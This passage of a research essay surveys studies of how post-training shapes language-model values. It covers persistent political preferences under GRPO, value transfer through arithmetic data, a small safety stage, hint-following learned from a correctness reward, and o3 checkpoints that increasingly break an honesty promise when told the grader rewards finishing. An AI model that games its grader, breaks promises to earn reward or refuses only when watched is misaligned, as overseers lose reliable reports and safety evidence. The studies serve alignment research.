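The same study is more informative about what RL leaves unchanged. Liu and colleagues made eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, then tried to bring each to 50% with more training.

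A second round of SFT removed the preference every time, with a mixture of between 40% and 60%. DPO on an even mixture changed the models little, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of examples from the other side. With GRPO, some models did not reach 50% under any mixture. Training paths that used both DPO and GRPO were worse at removing a preference than those that used only one.

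The difficulty with GRPO probably also comes from sampling. If a model gives the Democratic answer once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of containing at least one. If the rate is once in 1,000, the chance falls to 1.6%. RL can't reward an answer that the model never produces, so it would tend to preserve a strong preference created by SFT, even when the reward favors a different answer.

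Models with the same agreement score also differed in how often they switched answers when told to. The researchers prompted some models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other side's answer. Among models trained in two stages, those that were neutral after SFT and stayed neutral switched on 58% of the relevant questions. Those that were Republican after SFT switched on 2%, whether they ended up Republican or Democratic.

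Changing the weights gave a different ranking. When the researchers scaled back the last stage's update, the models that had gone from Republican to Democratic switched on 59% of questions, while the consistently Republican ones didn't switch. The newer preference was robust to a prompt but easy to undo by changing the weights. A test that records only a model's answers would miss this difference, which matters for whether a shift lasts. The experiment would be worth repeating on a released pair of models.

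### Opinions that pass through arithmetic

V3 and R1 trained on text from each other, much of it mathematics and code. Liu and colleagues found that such text can carry values, so even the mathematics and code could contaminate the comparison.

For each topic and training path, they chose two Llama-3.1-8B models with opposite preferences as teachers. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from one of three ordinary benchmarks, which covered common-sense language puzzles, general knowledge and grade-school arithmetic. The researchers fine-tuned smaller students on the answers and then gave the students the opinion questions. The measure was the difference between two students of the same kind:

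preference gap = agreement of the student with teacher A − agreement of the student with teacher B

Here teacher A agreed more with group 1 and teacher B more with group 2. The average gap was positive for every benchmark, training path, topic and kind of student. It was positive for the arithmetic set, where the teachers wrote out solutions in their own words, so a shared habit of choosing certain option numbers can't fully explain the gap. Teachers trained with SFT and then GRPO passed on the most, and those trained with SFT and then DPO passed on the least.

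None of the students started from the same weights as its teacher, and two of the three came from other model families, so transfer doesn't require a shared base. A short calculation shows why a shared base could still make transfer stronger.

Let the base model have weights θ₀ and let the teacher have weights θ₀ + Δ, where Δ contains everything the teacher has learned, opinions included. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs on some set of prompts differ from the base model's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student that also starts at θ₀ and takes one small step toward imitating those outputs, with squared error as the loss, changes its weights by

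δ = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then

Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. The student moves toward the teacher's weights, or at worst sideways, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from other weights, J is different and Δ has no particular meaning for it, so the guarantee disappears. The argument covers one small step and the weights as a whole, and a particular opinion could still move the wrong way.

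V3, R1 and the checkpoint that wrote R1's reasoning examples all descend from V3-Base, and a shared base favors this kind of transfer. A change in values from R1's first round of reinforcement learning could therefore have reached the final model through that checkpoint's solutions, even if no reader could detect it there. V3 could have picked up a similar change from the mathematics and code data derived from the internal R1 model.

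We don't know how large this effect was. DeepSeek kept only solutions with correct answers, which may have removed some of those that would pass on a preference, and it mixed them with many other examples. Liu and colleagues chose teachers with strong, deliberately trained opinions. Still, their result weakens the assumption that training on mathematics won't affect a model's values because the data contains no opinions.

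### Thirty prompts and a five-point gap

A late safety stage can have an effect as large as the gap between two released models. Latif and colleagues showed this with VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-3B. They sampled eight responses from each model to each of 200 harmful requests, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the complete responses, including any reasoning traces. The unsafe rate was 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B and 15.4% for VibeThinker.

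They then trained VibeThinker on 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests, rewarding it for refusing the harmful ones and helping with the harmless ones. They used evolution strategies, a trial-and-error method. In each round, they made 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scored the copies' responses, and moved the model's weights toward the changes that scored best. A second term in the update pulled the weights back toward their starting point. During training, each request came with an instruction to refuse harmful requests, but the researchers removed this instruction for the test.

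| Model | Unsafe rate, whole response | Correct on 200 mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| After evolution strategies, with the pull toward the start | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| After evolution strategies, without the pull | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| After GRPO with the same reward | 15.2% | 88.0% |

The best version had an unsafe rate 5.5 points below VibeThinker's (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.6) and had lost almost none of its mathematical ability.

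If the developers had released only that version, an observer would have seen that its 9.9% was slightly below Qwen2.5-3B's 10.5% and concluded that reasoning training leaves safety intact. R1 had a safety stage in its last 400 steps, which could have offset an earlier loss of safety that its published unsafe rate would not show. A gap of this size could also arise if only one of two otherwise similar models had a safety stage.

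GRPO's failure shows that a late safety stage doesn't always work. GRPO used more requests than evolution strategies (1,000 against 30) but generated fewer responses (19,200 against 90,000), so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

The evidence comes from one training run per method, and the same Claude model supplied the training reward and judged the test. Earlier exploratory runs had also used the 200 test requests. Latif and colleagues didn't properly measure whether the safer model refuses more harmless requests. Single tests were also unstable. When they tested the same models twice with one response per request, the GRPO version was 3.0 points worse than VibeThinker once and 5.5 points better the other time. Several of the gaps between released models are no larger than that.

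### When a reward for arithmetic teaches deference

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) rewarded correct answers and then looked for a change in something else, which none of the experiments above did. They trained a Qwen2.5 chat model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic, using a group-based method like GRPO. Each question came with a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested D. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct.

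The researchers varied how often the hints were right during training. They then asked 512 questions with wrong hints and measured how much the answer changed when they changed the hint.

| Hints correct in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The published example has four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Hints therefore became worth following only when they were right more often than that. A model that couldn't yet do the arithmetic could earn more reward by following such hints, and in some runs it never stopped. In the runs without hints, the model learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly.

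Soubki and colleagues describe such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to track a trait under natural selection. Let s be 1 if a response shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in how common the trait is equals

change in trait = Cov(ω, s)

If half of all responses follow the hint, and a training step makes those 10% more likely and the rest 10% less likely, the covariance is 0.05 and the trait rises from 50% to 55%. In the experiment, the sum of these covariances matched the measured change to within 0.016 on average.

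They compare the process to the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev's foxes, which he bred for tameness and which also developed floppy ears. The comparison is a little loose, because floppy ears didn't make a fox tame, while following a hint that is usually right does produce correct answers. Following the hint is closer to a shortcut that training rewarded than to a side effect like the ears.

The equation helps to show where a change in refusals could come from. A chat model hardly ever refuses a mathematics problem, so s is zero for nearly every attempt and training has almost no refusals to select for or against. Any effect on harmful requests must come through the weights that the model uses for both mathematics problems and harmful requests. The equation would still hold if a researcher measured ω on harmful requests, but it could only account for a change after the fact, not predict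 whether ω favors complying.

The differences between runs matter as much as the average. When the hints were right 75% of the time, the same recipe produced deference in two of three runs. DeepSeek released one R1, and a second run of its recipe might have produced a model with somewhat different habits.

### How far a model has to move

One argument for expecting few side effects is that RL trains a model on its own attempts. Suppose the starting model solves a problem in a share p of its attempts. Of all the models that always solve it, the nearest one in KL divergence simply drops the wrong attempts and keeps the right ones in their old proportions. Its distance from the start is

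KL = log(1/p)

or about 1.8 if the starting model succeeds once in six attempts. A trait changes in this nearest model only to the extent that correct attempts already showed it more or less often than wrong ones. SFT has no such tie to the starting model, because its examples can come from anywhere.

The distance grows as problems get harder, and is about 6.9 if the starting model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. Training also may not arrive at the nearest model that gets the answers right, since all such models earn the same reward. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that rewarding checkable answers permits unlimited drift in the language of reasoning traces, while SFT does not. In Koller's experiments, drift appeared when the task was new to the model and prompting couldn't already produce the behavior in the base model.

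This result shows strange language in traces, which isn't a change in values, so it doesn't establish that refusals or opinions drift too. It does show that RL doesn't always stay near its starting point. Olmo 3's RL stage barely changed the variety of its answers or its pattern of giving in to users, but that is only one family's training, and a longer run on harder problems could change more.

### One o3 run at different stages

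The most direct evidence that RL can change what a large model chooses comes from OpenAI's o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied checkpoints from one RL run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. It tested whether the model increasingly did what it believed its grader would reward, even when users or developers wanted something else.

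In ordinary use these motives are hard to tell apart, because a grader usually rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned one on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents in which the two preferences are swapped. They put this information in training documents instead of the prompt because a model might disbelieve a prompt or recognize it as a test.

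Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often they broke it.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew by 62 points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the late checkpoints also followed the grader's supposed preferences on style, such as which quotation marks to use, more than the early checkpoints did.

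This design holds fixed almost everything that differs between V3 and R1. The checkpoints come from the same RL run, with the same base model and earlier training, so they differ only in how far into the run each was saved. The training has no safety stage that could repair or mask a change along the way.

However, training on the invented documents has effects of its own. At the early checkpoint, both sets lowered the rate of broken promises well below its earlier level, probably because both contain a lot about honesty. At the late checkpoint, the model was already breaking its promise at about the 87% rate in the table before it was trained on the documents, so the ones about finishing the task didn't teach it to lie. The large change came from the documents that said the grader rewards honesty.

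The coding evaluations partly rule out another possible explanation, that late checkpoints simply learn more from documents than early ones. If that were all, the gap should also have grown when the documents set two other authorities against each other, with no grader involved. That gap changed comparatively little over the run.

Reward-seeking could make comparisons of unsafe rates misleading. A model that refuses because it expects a grader to approve will do well on a safety test, but may behave differently when it expects no grader. Its unsafe rate could fall during RL while its reasons for refusing became less dependable.

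The effect may not be general. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RL and found no such effect. This was one person's project for a training course, but its models, documents and outputs are public, whereas outsiders can't examine the o3 checkpoints.

Variety in the training tasks might explain the disagreement. A habit that helps in only one kind of task is reinforced only when that task comes up, while working out what the grader rewards can help in every task. If 1,000 training steps cover 10 kinds of task, each local habit is reinforced about 100 times. If they cover 1,000 kinds, each is reinforced about once, but the general strategy can still be reinforced at every step. *Physics of RL* develops this idea in a toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking prevail even when it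 is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common.

Olmo 3's RL covered mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. If o3's run covered many more kinds of task, the toy model's hypothesis would fit both results, but so would a difference in the models' size or in the length of their training. Repeating one run with the same compute but a different number of task types would distinguish between these explanations. R1-Zero, which was trained on five kinds of problem, would be near the low end of the range of task types.
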